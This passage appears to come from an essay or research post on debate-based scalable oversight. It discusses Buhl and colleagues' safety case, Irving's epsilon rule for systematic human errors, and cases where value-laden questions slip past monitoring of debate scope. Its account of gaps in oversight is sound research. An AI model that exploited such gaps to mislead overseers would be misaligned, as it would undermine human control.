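Buhl and colleagues suggest running trial debates in subjects such as mathematics, where developers can compare people's judgements with known answers. They accept that the results may not carry over to questions that nobody can verify. For those questions, a developer could check whether people's judgements look reasonable and avoid known biases, but would miss unknown biases and would still have to decide how much error is acceptable. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues also warn in *Confirmation Bias* that evaluators' biases can cause systematic errors in scalable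 oversight.

Other guarantees have the same gap. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person checks a model's claims one round at a time. The guarantee depends on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person makes a mistake in carrying out the check. Both rates are meaningless for a claim that may be neither true nor false.

The stability requirement in the protocol behind the safety case wouldn't rule out a clash of intuitions either, so the overseer would get an answer that looked as secure as any other.

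Debaters could be allowed to block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* works out one version, which assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions and that nobody knows which ones. Bob may then replace the human answers to any questions he likes, up to that fraction. Alice can win only if her argument still holds after his replacements.

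This rule helps with the clinic's message because Alice loses whichever side she argues. If she argues that the message is legitimate, Bob replaces the answer about approval, and if she argues the opposite, he replaces it the other way. The overseer can run both debates, see that neither answer is secure, and withhold the label. But the rule would also defeat many sound arguments that depend on a single human judgement. Wei Dai raised a similar concern, that Bob might always be able to reject the few answers that matter to a particular question.

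Dai also asked how anyone could set $\varepsilon$ without known answers to compare against. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote the post, replied that for some questions a larger and more expert team can give better answers, which allows an estimate of $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, developers could raise $\varepsilon$ until the protocol stops making progress and then lower it slightly, though he said this option was not amazing. More experts won't help with a clash of intuitions if they are as divided as everyone else.

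Recursive narrowing makes $\varepsilon$ even harder to choose. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally meet from the questions debaters bring to them. Suppose people are wrong or hopelessly divided on only 1% of ordinary questions. Debaters who keep narrowing to what remains in dispute may end most of their debates in that 1%, so a value of $\varepsilon$ that looks safe for everyday judgement could be far too low for the questions where debates end.

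Buhl and colleagues avoid much of this by excluding value judgements from the assistant's work. They expect moral and emotional bias, but not reasoning errors, to be less common in AI research. Researchers also rely on hunches about which projects are promising, and these hunches may be hard to defend step by step. They are less troubling than moral intuitions because projects eventually succeed or fail, which can give researchers some of the feedback that Kahneman and Klein's conditions require.

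The exclusion works only if somebody can recognise a value judgement. UK AISI's summary of the sketch says that developers would log and monitor questions to keep them within scope, but a question can look empirical and still depend on a value. For example, a developer might ask which of two training methods is safer. Two debaters agree that the first produces one severe failure per thousand tasks and the second produces fifty mild ones. They also agree on what each failure would cost to repair, but they disagree about which method is safer because one thinks a rare disaster is worse than frequent small harms with the same total cost. The original question would not have alerted the monitors to this disagreement. After the debate, the developer can discard the verdict, keep the failure rates, and ask the people who would bear the failures which kind they would rather risk.
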